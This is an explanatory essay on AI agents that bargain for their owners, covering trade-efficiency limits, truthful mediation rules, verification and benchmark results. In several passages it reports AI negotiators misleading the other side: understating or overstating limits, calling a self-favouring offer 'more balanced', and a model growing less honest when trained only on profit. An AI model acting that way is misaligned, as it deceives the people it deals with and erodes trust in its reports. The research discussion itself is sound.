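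Total gains would then fall from $14.06 to a little under $10 per encounter. That drop is larger than the $2.60 gap between the second-best and efficient trade, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite limit would be the smaller problem for an agent this poorly informed. The agent would also sometimes buy at a loss. If it reported $50 for an owner whose true value was $30, it would pay between $33 and $42 whenever it made a deal.

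Yes-or-no questions may help more than a general chat. An agent that halves the range with each question could narrow the price to within a dollar in seven questions. But many people have no exact limit in mind for a used book and may answer the later questions almost at random. A posted price mostly avoids this problem, because the agent only needs to know whether the good is worth more than that price to its principal.

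Aldridge sees a similar change in the history of market design. The main obstacle was first how rationally traders behaved, then how fast they could act and who controlled the order of transactions. Now it is how much participants can report about what they want.

Closing a deal is no evidence that the agent knew its user's true price either. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents that bargain for their users, shows that reaching an agreement does not prove that an agent represented its user faithfully. The benchmark can automatically check whether an agent met its duties to its user because the testers invented the users and wrote their preferences and secrets. In a real purchase, only the user knows the true price, and may prefer not to reveal it.

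### Agents that never lie

Developers could try to build agents that always report the prices they are given. If every agent in a market did this, everyone knew it, and owners also told their agents the truth, nobody would have to pay for honesty. The agents could use the plain midpoint rule, complete every worthwhile sale and reach the full $16.67 per encounter. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem does not rule this out, because it applies to traders who can misreport.

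A ban on false statements would not be enough, since an agent could still shade its offers without lying. The rule has to require the agent to state its reservation price.

The harder problem is the owner, who can give an honest agent a false limit just as it could write one into instructions that the agent will disclose. The table shows each side's average gain per encounter under the midpoint rule when both agents are honest and each owner knows how the other instructs its agent:

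| | Seller tells its agent the truth | Seller misleads its agent |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer tells its agent the truth | Buyer $8.33, seller $8.33 | Buyer $3.70, seller $11.11 |
| Buyer misleads its agent | Buyer $11.11, seller $3.70 | Buyer $7.03, seller $7.03 |

Each owner does better by misleading its agent, whatever the other does, but if both do so, each loses $1.30 compared with what they would get if both were honest. The honest agents are in effect part of the mechanism, and the owners' instructions to them are the reports. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applies to this larger mechanism as it did to the original one. As Aldridge notes, the impossibility remains, and only the place where its cost arises changes.

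An owner who dislikes lying can get the same result in other ways. The owner can order the agent not to spend more than $53.33, which is an instruction rather than a claim about value, or hire an agent from a developer with lower standards. If everyone else in the market is candid, an agent that shades its bids earns buyers an extra $2.78 per encounter on average, so developers could profit from selling one.

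Under a truthful rule, the owner has no reason to mislead its own agent. Under the truthful midpoint rule, a buyer with a true value of $80 who gave its agent a limit of $53.33 would lose $3.56 on average, the same as if the agent had understated the value. Some owners would still mislead their agents, from habit or for fear that an agent will spend up to its limit, but the agent could show them the calculation to check.

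Honest agents are still useful under a truthful rule. With the truthful midpoint rule, honesty is the best strategy only if the other side is honest too, and an owner is more likely to expect honesty if it knows that the other agent will not shade its report. Honest agents also make it harder for useless reports to become the norm in a market. But they cannot replace a truthful rule unless something also keeps the owners candid.

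### Looking past the owner's instructions

One reply is that a capable agent could estimate its owner's reservation price from emails, past purchases, searches and bank statements, if it has access to them, rather than rely on what the owner reports. An owner who had spent a week looking at bicycles priced around $80 would find it hard to convince such an agent that $53.33 was the limit.

However, the agent would have to give its owner's instruction no weight at all. Suppose it estimated from the records that the bicycle was worth $80 to the agent's owner, and reported the average of this estimate and the limit the owner gave. An owner who wanted it to report $53.33 would claim a limit of $26.67. If the agent ignored the instruction, the owner would have to accept prices above their stated limit, and few people would choose such an agent. A marketplace might be able to require everyone to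 use one, but owners could still make the sensitive purchases on another account or keep the relevant records out of the agent's reach.

*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) offers a way to think about evidence that can be hidden but not forged. In its model, an agent can conceal an ability or source of information it has but cannot fake one it lacks. This determines which other kinds of agent it can pass for. The model does not assume that anyone can verify an agent's objectives or beliefs.

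Requiring evidence in price bargaining prevents a lie only if the liar would have to forge evidence rather than hide it. A buyer wants to appear less eager than it is. If it has a contract to resell a machine for $80, it can hide the contract and pass for a buyer that has none, even if nobody can forge such contracts. A seller wants its costs to look high. If the mediator accepts a claim of high costs only with signed invoices, a manufacturer whose parts cost $40 cannot claim $60 without forging them. Similarly, the mediator could accept a low limit from a buyer that shows a rival shop's firm offer to sell the same good at that price.

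If the mediator could verify every seller's cost, the theorem would no longer apply, because it requires private information on both sides. The mediator could set the price equal to the verified cost, and every buyer with a higher value would accept. Buyers would receive the whole $16.67 as information rents, and sellers would only recover their costs. A seller that expects $7.03 under the truthful midpoint rule therefore has little reason to let the mediator verify its cost on those terms.

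### Reputation and penalties

An owner who deals often might report honestly to protect their reputation, but a false reservation price is rarely detected. If the $80 buyer reports $53.33 and gets the good, nothing later shows that it would have paid more, unless it resells the good at a profit. The lie is more likely to be detected when it prevents a trade. Facing honest sellers, this buyer loses a worthwhile trade in 27% of encounters. If it then pays $70 elsewhere, a marketplace can see that $53.33 was not its limit, although the buyer can still say that its needs changed.

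Fines have the same problem. Under the midpoint rule, a buyer who values the good at *v* dollars gains up to *v*²/1200 dollars by misleading its agent when the seller is honest, which is $8.33 for a buyer with a value of $100. If one lie in a hundred were detected, the fine would have to exceed $833 to deter this buyer. Fines of that size would also fall on honest owners whose agents had misjudged what they wanted, which happened often in Project Swap. The law would also have to change in places where it lets negotiators misstate their bottom line.

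Penalties make more sense for lies that leave evidence, such as an altered invoice or an invented offer from a rival. If forging invoices and offers is risky enough, a mediator can rely on them to support claims about cost or value.

Reputation is a better check on the companies that make agents than on the people who use them. A single model may bargain in millions of deals, and outsiders can give it invented reservation prices to see whether it reports them correctly. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) discusses how to make such tests trustworthy when the tester might be corrupt. Instead of vouching for the agent, the tester should publish a signed transcript of a test that anyone can repeat, so that others can catch it if it fabricates results. The transcripts would go into a public log that nobody can edit, like the logs that already record the certificates websites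 use to prove their identity.

In this way, a tester could establish that an agent told to pay up to $80 always reports $80, provided the agent cannot tell tests from real deals. Nobody can run the same test on the owner, because only the owner knows their true price.

### What software can verify

An owner with a reservation price gives the agent an instruction, the agent turns it into a report, and the mechanism uses both agents' reports to set a price or refuse the trade. Software can verify the last two steps.

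Sealed hardware is one way to do this. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes a scheme in which the hardware's signed attestation identifies the running program and ties it to its input and output. If the owner entered $53.33, the attestation can show that the agent reported $53.33 and that the mechanism used that figure, but not that the owner would have refused to pay $60.

This guarantee, called execution integrity, does not by itself keep the input secret. A bargaining design would need to protect the reservation price separately, or proving that the agent followed its instructions might reveal them.

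*When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) separates evidence about how a program ran from evidence about the information it used. In Xie's model, a seller's pricing agent and a buyer's purchasing agent deal with each other repeatedly. The pricing agent may use traces the buyer has left and data about the wider population. The purchasing agent may know private facts its principal has told it.

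The two agents can agree on what is fair and still fail to trade. Suppose both agree to split the gains equally and know the seller's cost is $40. The seller's agent estimates that the good is worth $80 to the buyer and asks for $60. The buyer's agent puts the value at $60, considers $50 fair and refuses. Xie describes this kind of failure as "Same fairness rule, different posterior, no trade", where a posterior is an estimate that takes the available evidence into account.

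Attesting the signal means proving what information the seller's agent had. In this example, proof that its data pointed to $80 could persuade the buyer's agent that $60 was a fair price. Attesting execution means proving that the program followed its stated rule, which would show that the seller had not added $5 to the rule's output. Neither proves what the good is worth to the buyer, and Xie does not treat verified execution as proof of true value.

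A buyer's owner can exploit this gap by falsely telling its purchasing agent that the owner hardly needs the good. The agent can still prove that it received this information and processed it correctly. Signed evidence from a third party, such as a bank or a rival shop, is more informative because the owner did not write it.

Albayaydh and Zhao propose building checks into the standards that agents already use to communicate. The best-known standard for communication between agents is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025 and more than 150 organisations had adopted by 2026. It covers how agents find each other, delegate tasks and exchange messages, but does not require a negotiation to be efficient or hard to manipulate.

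The proposal adds a program that sits between the agents and checks each message against the rules of the negotiation. If a message breaks a firm rule, for example by making an offer after the deadline, the program returns it to the sender. It passes on suspicious but permitted messages with a warning, and logs everything. In an auction, each agent submits a sealed commitment to its bid and reveals the bid later. The program checks that the two match, so an agent cannot lower its bid after learning more. It also keeps bids from reaching rivals before the auction closes.

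These checks would be useful to a marketplace, which could use the log to prove that it had followed its own rule. Some details need more work. For example, one bargaining rule requires an agent to give a reason if it makes an offer worse for itself twice in a row, because it may be confused. But the rule would also apply to a seller that comes down from $70 to $65 and then to $60, which most people would call ordinary haggling.

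Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that the program cannot detect manipulation in ordinary language if the message keeps to the required format. It also cannot detect a false value. In their second-price auctions, 29 of Llama 3.1's 30 winning bids differed from its true value even though the checks were running. The researchers knew this only because they had assigned the values themselves.

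## Testing a mechanism against plain haggling

A tester who assigns the reservation prices can fairly compare a trading rule with plain haggling by having many pairs of agents trade using both methods.

### What to measure

The share of encounters that end in a deal is easy to count but is a misleading measure of performance. If two agents in the running example always agreed, whatever their values and costs, they would produce no net gain on average. Values and costs both average $50, so the losses on bad sales would cancel the gains on good ones. The truthful midpoint rule completes only 56% of the worthwhile sales but secures 84% of the possible gains, because the sales it misses are the least valuable.

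The main measure should therefore be the average gain per encounter, as a share of first-best ($16.67) and of second-best ($14.06). The test must include encounters in which no sale is worthwhile, because otherwise agents that agree to everything will look perfect.

The average gain per completed sale also helps show whether extra sales from haggling will last. With evenly spread numbers, this average must be at least $50 in any voluntary, unsubsidised equilibrium. If haggling agents average only $40, at least one side is bargaining less well than it could. Its owner would profit from switching to a different agent, so the extra sales would last only until owners noticed.

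A test should count deals at a loss separately, because total gains can be high even when some traders lose money. If a buyer who values an item at $80 pays $90 to a seller who values it at $40, the sale adds $40 to total gains, but the buyer loses $10. The test should also measure how gains are split between buyers and sellers, and any difference in price between owners of strong and weak agents, because total gains don't reflect either one.

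False statements are the hardest to measure. Under a mechanism, a program can compare each agent's report with its assigned limit, but in free conversation an agent can mislead without mentioning its limit. Erdogan and colleagues describe a GPT-5.1 agent that called its counteroffer "more balanced" when the offer raised the agent's own share of the gains from 27% to 93%.

*Used Car Salesbots?* gives another language model each conversation and both true reservation prices, and has it score the agent's honesty. A score of 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true claims, 2 means withholding information without lying, and 4 means being fully helpful even against the agent's own interest. Two judge models from different companies ranked the experiments almost identically but disagreed on the boundary between 0 and 1, so comparisons between agents are more reliable than the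 scores themselves.

### Sealed offers and conversation between people

People submitting sealed offers under the midpoint rule roughly follow the straight-line equilibrium, according to the eight experiments in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*. This doesn't prove they have worked out the equilibrium, because a mixture of two simpler habits produces the same offers on average, as Possajennikov and Saran (2018) point out in *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players*.

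In the running example, an $80 buyer who assumes that sellers' asking prices are evenly spread from $0 to $100 offers $53.33. A buyer who expects the seller to reason the same way offers $64.44. If a quarter of buyers think like the first and the rest like the second, their average offer is $61.67, which equals the equilibrium offer.

Possajennikov and Saran tested a case in which the two explanations predict different results. The seller's cost was equally likely to be 10 or 70, and the buyer's value was equally likely to be 30 or 90. In one equilibrium, every worthwhile sale goes through because a seller with cost 10 and a buyer with value 30 both name 30, while a seller with cost 70 and a buyer with value 90 both name 70. The human subjects didn't settle on this equilibrium, and some worthwhile sales failed.

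In other sessions, some of the traders were computers that always named their true value or cost. In theory this should reduce the gains from trade. A buyer with a value of 30 makes no profit by offering 30 to a seller who also names 30, so it would rather offer 10 and hope to meet an honest computer with a cost of 10. But the subjects shaded about as much as before, and the gains did not fall. In some settings they rose, but only because the computers were honest. This is mildly encouraging for a market that mixes honest and strategic agents, at least until the strategic ones learn to exploit the honest ones.

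Conversation changes the results more. *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (Valley, Thompson and colleagues, 2002) found that people who could communicate before making their offers did better than the equilibrium predicts, especially when they talked face to face. They used what Valley and colleagues call "dyadic" strategies, in which a pair agrees on a single price that reflects both sides' numbers. *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining* (McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman) compared face-to-face talk, written messages and silence before sealed offers to find out how communication helps people beat that prediction.

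Possajennikov and Saran also let some subjects talk face to face. Many pairs either revealed their true numbers to each other or agreed on a price, and the gains rose. But enough people misstated their numbers to prevent some worthwhile sales, so even these pairs did not reach full efficiency.

### Why talk can beat the limit

These results do not contradict the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which assumes that people misstate their numbers whenever they gain by it, because some people don't. Suppose half of the pairs in the running example tell each other the truth and trade at the midpoint, while the rest follow the equilibrium. The gains would average $15.36 per encounter, or 92% of first-best, which is more than any truthful, voluntary and unsubsidised mechanism can produce. Candid people would lose out when their partner shades.

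A few such people may be enough. Saran's *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining* adds a small proportion of traders who always reveal their true numbers and say they are keen to trade. This can make strategic traders more moderate in conversation too, because a trader who makes extreme claims might miss a favourable deal with an honest partner.

AI agents could be honest more reliably than people, since a developer can train every copy of an agent to be candid. But the benefit of talk might not last, because an owner can replace a candid agent with one that shades the values it reports, whereas a person who dislikes lying dislikes it in every negotiation.

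Written messages between strangers help in a real market, though less than face-to-face talk does in a laboratory. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023), in *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown*, studied a change to eBay's German site in May 2016. Buyers and sellers had been able to exchange only prices. After the change, website users could add a message of up to 250 characters, but mobile app users could not.

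Backus and colleagues compared the two groups in 3.3 million negotiations before and after the change. They estimated that messages made a sale eight percentage points more likely among the people who used them. Since 44% of negotiations usually succeeded, this meant about 14% fewer failures. The effect grew over the first four weeks as frequent sellers learned what to write, so a test of AI agents should also run long enough for the agents, or their owners, to learn from earlier deals.

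### How much real haggling loses

The eBay data do not include reservation prices, so they can't show how many of the failed negotiations should have ended in a sale. *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2020) estimated this for the American wholesale used-car market. There, an auction house first takes bids on each car. If the highest bid is below the seller's secret reserve price, the seller and the highest bidder can bargain by exchanging offers. Larsen's data covered about 265,000 of these negotiations, including the failed ones.

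He estimated how much buyers valued the cars from their auction bids. For sellers, he used their responses to the auction price, which serves as the first offer. A seller who accepts $8,000 cannot value the car at more than that, and one who walks away presumably values it at that much or more. These responses give only a range for sellers' valuations, so his results are ranges too.

Bargaining failed about 35% of the time, and in more than half of the failures the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. The lost sales would have created 17–23% of the possible gains on cars offered by dealers, and 12–20% on cars offered by large institutions such as rental companies.

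The theorem explains very little of this loss. Larsen calculated that the second-best rule would fall only $9 to $59 per car short of first-best, whereas real bargaining fell $377 to $1,123 short of second-best on dealers' cars. Private information alone may have caused so little loss because the auction had already identified the highest bidder and set a minimum price.

This is strong evidence that experienced professionals lose some of the possible gains from trade when they haggle, but weaker evidence that a mechanism would recover them. The second-best rule assumes that the designer and the traders all know the priors, and Larsen notes that a real procedure may also need rules simple enough for its users to understand. A tester should therefore compare haggling with a rule that a platform could actually run.

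People might not cooperate with such a rule either. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* reports that decision-makers kept shading their bids even when truthful bidding was strictly dominant. Owners may do the same when they tell an agent their limit.

### Fifteen thousand negotiations between models

Language models bargain differently from people. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, then gave language models the same chips and private values. GPT-4o gained about as much as the people, but the people tended to propose roughly equal swaps, while the models made generous offers that others rarely refused. A conventional program that calculated the most profitable offer gained more than either, although the other players often rejected its proposals.

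*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test with two-sided private prices. Five models from 2025 each bargained as buyer and as seller against every model, including themselves. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 products, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. A sale was worthwhile for 400 of the products and impossible without a loss for the other 200. The agents had up to ten rounds and made binding offers through a separate command, which distinguished those offers from prices mentioned in conversation.

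The models completed about 94% of worthwhile sales. OpenAI's o3 did best, completing 98% as a buyer and 96% as a seller, while Gemini 2.5 Flash completed only 86% as a buyer. Every model made deals at a loss in under 1% of these cases.

When no sale could benefit both sides, some sellers still gave in to the buyer and sold at a loss. With o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 did this in 11.5% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. Across all five sellers, o3 drew its opponent into a loss 5% of the time and almost never accepted one itself. The prompts told every agent to calculate its gain before agreeing, so less careful prompts might have produced more of these mistakes. In bargaining tests by Erdogan and colleagues, the newer Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a losing offer in 8.9% of negotiations when it knew nothing about the other side's number, and never when it knew the exact number.

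Tough bargainers kept more of the gains. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. Although o3 then lowered its price faster than any other seller, it still ended with 77% of the gains. As a buyer, it conceded most slowly and kept 47%, the highest share of any buyer. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, yet it kept only 24% and closed the fewest deals.

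These deal rates are far above the 56% of worthwhile sales that the running example's best truthful rule completes, but the test was also much easier. For an item advertised on Craigslist at $100, the researchers drew the seller's cost evenly from $30 to $45 and the buyer's value evenly from $20 to $105. Sellers' costs were so similar that one fixed price would work well:

| Posted price | Worthwhile sales completed | Share of first-best | Sellers' share of the gains |
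|---|---|---|---|
| $45 | 89% | 98% | 20% |
| $60 | 67% | 89% | 50% |

At $45, the platform would complete fewer of the worthwhile sales than the haggling models did, but would lose only 2% of the gains. A tester who compared only deal rates would prefer haggling, perhaps wrongly. The posted price would also change how buyers and sellers split the gains, since sellers took about 63% on average in the tournament.

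If buyers' and sellers' values were evenly spread and the models completed 94% of worthwhile sales of every size, they would gain an average of $15.67 per encounter, more than under the second-best rule. But the gain per completed sale would average only $33, below the $50 that an equilibrium requires, so some owners could profit by switching to a tougher agent.

### Misleading agents, and agents trained on profit

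In *Used Car Salesbots?*, five models bargained against copies of themselves over cheap groceries. The two agents named prices simultaneously for up to six rounds, and each could attach a message. They traded at the midpoint as soon as the prices crossed. Between 97.5% and 100% of negotiations ended in a deal.

The theorem does not apply here, because the buyer always valued the good more than the seller did. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's cost was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's value was between $2.10 and $3.00. A posted price of $2.10 would have produced a deal every time, and so would agents that accepted any offer.

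The test is more useful for studying honesty. In some negotiations, one agent knew both numbers while the other knew only a range. The informed agents scored between 1.0 and 1.3 out of 4 for honesty, which mostly means they made misleading claims rather than told outright lies. But one Claude Opus 4.7 seller stated a minimum about $1 above its true one, which is a large amount for groceries.

But misleading the other side wasn't profitable. The uninformed agent took between 58% and 70% of the gains. It often opened with a price beyond the other side's true limit, because it didn't know the limit, and then conceded. The informed agent made more moderate opening offers. When the researchers removed the messages from GPT-5.2's negotiations, an uninformed buyer lost about half of its advantage, but an uninformed seller kept nearly all of its own, so most of the effect came from the offers.

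This changed when the researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it only for its share of the gains. Training the buyer moved the price in its favour by about 45% of the available gain in the condition it trained on. Training the seller moved the price by 35% to 47%, depending on the method. With one method, the untrained buyer paid more on average than the good was worth to it.

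As the trained agents' profits rose, their honesty fell by 0.35 points for buyers and up to 0.72 for sellers, although the reward had no term for deception. When the researchers trained a single model to play both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals and lost up to 14% of the possible gains. The experiment tested only one small model with its reasoning switched off, so larger models may respond differently.

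Bergemann and colleagues ran into a related problem when they trained two small Qwen models. Imitating a stronger model's negotiations roughly doubled the small models' share of the gains but lowered their deal rates. When the models were then rewarded for results against GPT-4.1, their deal rates recovered, but they gave up some of the gains. The reward didn't distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad deal, so the models learned to close deals.

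A comparison that uses only the models on sale today could make haggling look better than it is. A developer who wants to sell a better bargaining agent can train it to earn more from haggling, which may lower both honesty and total gains. Under a truthful rule, the same training should not change an honest agent's reports, because no other report earns more.

### When full disclosure hurts

If agents lose deals because they hide their numbers, revealing them should help. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, when both agents knew both numbers, they agreed at least 98.8% of the time and split the gains almost equally. Erdogan and colleagues got a very different result in a market with three buyers and three sellers. Each trader submitted one sealed price. A program then paired the highest bids with the lowest asks, and each pair traded at the midpoint if their prices crossed.

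They compared telling the traders everyone's exact numbers with telling them only who ranked above whom:

| Model playing every role | Share of first-best with rankings only | Share of first-best with exact numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

The program still matched the right buyers with the right sellers. The sales failed because sellers asked for more and buyers offered less once they could see how much there was to gain. The theorem cannot explain this loss, since nobody had any private information left.

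The most likely reason for the difference between the two studies is the number of attempts. Suppose a buyer and a seller both know that the good is worth $80 to the buyer and $40 to the seller. They have $40 to divide but no rule for dividing it. If the buyer offers $50 and the seller asks for $70, a one-shot auction ends with no sale. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, the same pair could try again up to five times. Agents with full information took 2.8 to 4.6 rounds on average to agree, which means that many first rounds must have ended without a deal. The agents could also use messages to settle on a fair price, which the auction did not allow.

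The other bargaining experiments by Erdogan and colleagues are consistent with this. With full information and only two messages, one side made an offer and the other could only accept or refuse. The side making the offer usually took nearly all the gains. With six messages, most models divided the gains much more evenly. Differences between the models probably matter too, since the two studies tested different ones.

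For a market designer, it matters who receives the agents' values as well as how exact those values are. In a separate game where agents swapped several resources, Erdogan and colleagues gave both agents' exact values to a mediator. It proposed the swap with the largest total gain, which the agents could accept or refuse, and the results were nearly optimal. When agents in the same markets negotiated directly, they did better knowing only each other's rankings than knowing each other's exact values. However, the researchers gave the mediator the true values. In a real market, it would need a rule that gave the agents a reason to report them.

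### Would a fixed rule help people with weaker agents?

Anthropic's Project Deal tested agents on goods that people owned. Anthropic ran four versions of the market with the same people and goods, and told participants which one was real only after they completed a survey. In two of the versions, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic could therefore compare what the two models achieved for the same person and the same item.

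Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and as a buyer it paid $2.45 less. These differences were large, since the average price was about $20. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on its sales or prices.

The people who got worse deals mostly did not notice. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. The volunteers were colleagues with $100 each to spend, and some asked their agents to be nice. Anthropic warns that agents working for competing companies could face very different incentives.

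A posted price would remove the price gap on any sale, because an agent can only accept or reject it. Under the truthful midpoint rule, a weaker agent could still hurt its owner by misreporting, but small errors would cost the owner little. An untruthful rule, such as trading at the midpoint of two sealed offers, would keep some of the gap, because an agent that better predicts the other side's offers would make better offers itself.

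Opus may have made some of its extra deals because it was better at finding trading partners, and no pricing rule would remove that advantage. The weaker agent might also understand its owner less well, and a truthful rule can only use the valuation the agent reports. A rule therefore looks more likely to close the gap in price than the gap in how well the agents serve their owners. Someone would also have to choose a sensible price or prior for each item, from broken bicycles to lab-grown rubies.

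### A test on the running example

A test of these ideas could give the same pairs of agents six ways to trade:

| Arm | What the agents do | Equilibrium gains with evenly spread numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Free haggling | Exchange offers and messages for up to ten rounds | At most $14.06 |
| Silent haggling | Exchange offers only | At most $14.06 |
| Sealed offers | Submit one price each and trade at the midpoint | At most $14.06 |
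| Posted price | Accept or refuse $50 | $12.50 |
| Truthful midpoint rule | Report once, with every refusal final | $14.06 |
| Truthful midpoint rule, then haggling | Report once, then haggle if the mediator refuses | At most $14.06 |

The silent haggling arm shows how much the agents' words affect the outcome. The last arm shows what happens when nobody can enforce a refusal to trade. If the agents report less honestly there than in the arm above it, the mediator's promise to refuse trades when the two reports are close helps keep the reports honest.

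The tester should also vary the priors, because a single one can favour either side. The second-best figures below apply to any truthful, voluntary and unsubsidised rule:

| Seller's cost | Buyer's value | First-best | Second-best | Best posted price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $100 | $0 to $100 | $16.67 | $14.06 | $12.50 |
| $0 to $60 | $40 to $100 | $40.37 | $38.26 | $34.72 |
| $0 to $50 | $50 to $100 | $50.00 | $50.00 | $50.00 |
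| Always $1 | $10 to $100, mostly near $10 | $32.03 | $32.03 | $32.03 |

The first three rows use evenly spread numbers. In the third, every sale is worthwhile and can be completed at a price of $50, so any lost sale is due to the haggling. The fourth is the earlier case in which a seller that makes a single final offer does best to ask for $100 and loses nine sales out of ten. An agent that opens high and then comes down, as o3 did, might avoid most of that loss. A further run should give the mediator the wrong prior, because the mediator's rule, unlike free haggling, depends on the prior.

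Every arm should use the same list of values and costs. The truthful midpoint rule and the $50 posted price differ by $1.56 per encounter in the first row, while the gain from a single encounter can be anything up to $100. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level requires about 250 encounters if the arms share the same numbers, but about 3,750 per arm if each arm uses fresh ones. Haggling adds its own randomness, so a thousand shared value and cost pairs would be a sensible minimum.

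The first stage would use agents as their developers sell them, including pairs of unequal strength. In each arm of the second stage, the tester would tune one side's agent for profit, then the other side's, and repeat until neither improves much. This imitates what owners and developers would do in a real market. In the third stage, people would act as the owners. The tester would promise to pay a buyer $80 for the good, let the buyer keep the difference between $80 and the price the agent paid, and record the limit the buyer gave the agent.

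If haggling earns less than the posted price after tuning, a platform should prefer the posted price, which also leaves no room for bluffing. The truthful midpoint rule would have to beat the posted price by enough to cover the cost of a trusted mediator, even when its prior is somewhat wrong. Large gaps between the prices that strong and weak agents get, or frequent deals at a loss, would count against haggling even if its total gains were slightly higher.

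Haggling would be the better choice if, after the tuning, its average gain from trade stayed above $14.06 with evenly spread numbers and weaker agents didn't lose money. No equilibrium can exceed that figure, so the agents would have to be giving up profit to be candid. The tester should then check whether owners in the third stage would keep such an agent after seeing how much more a less candid one could earn them.
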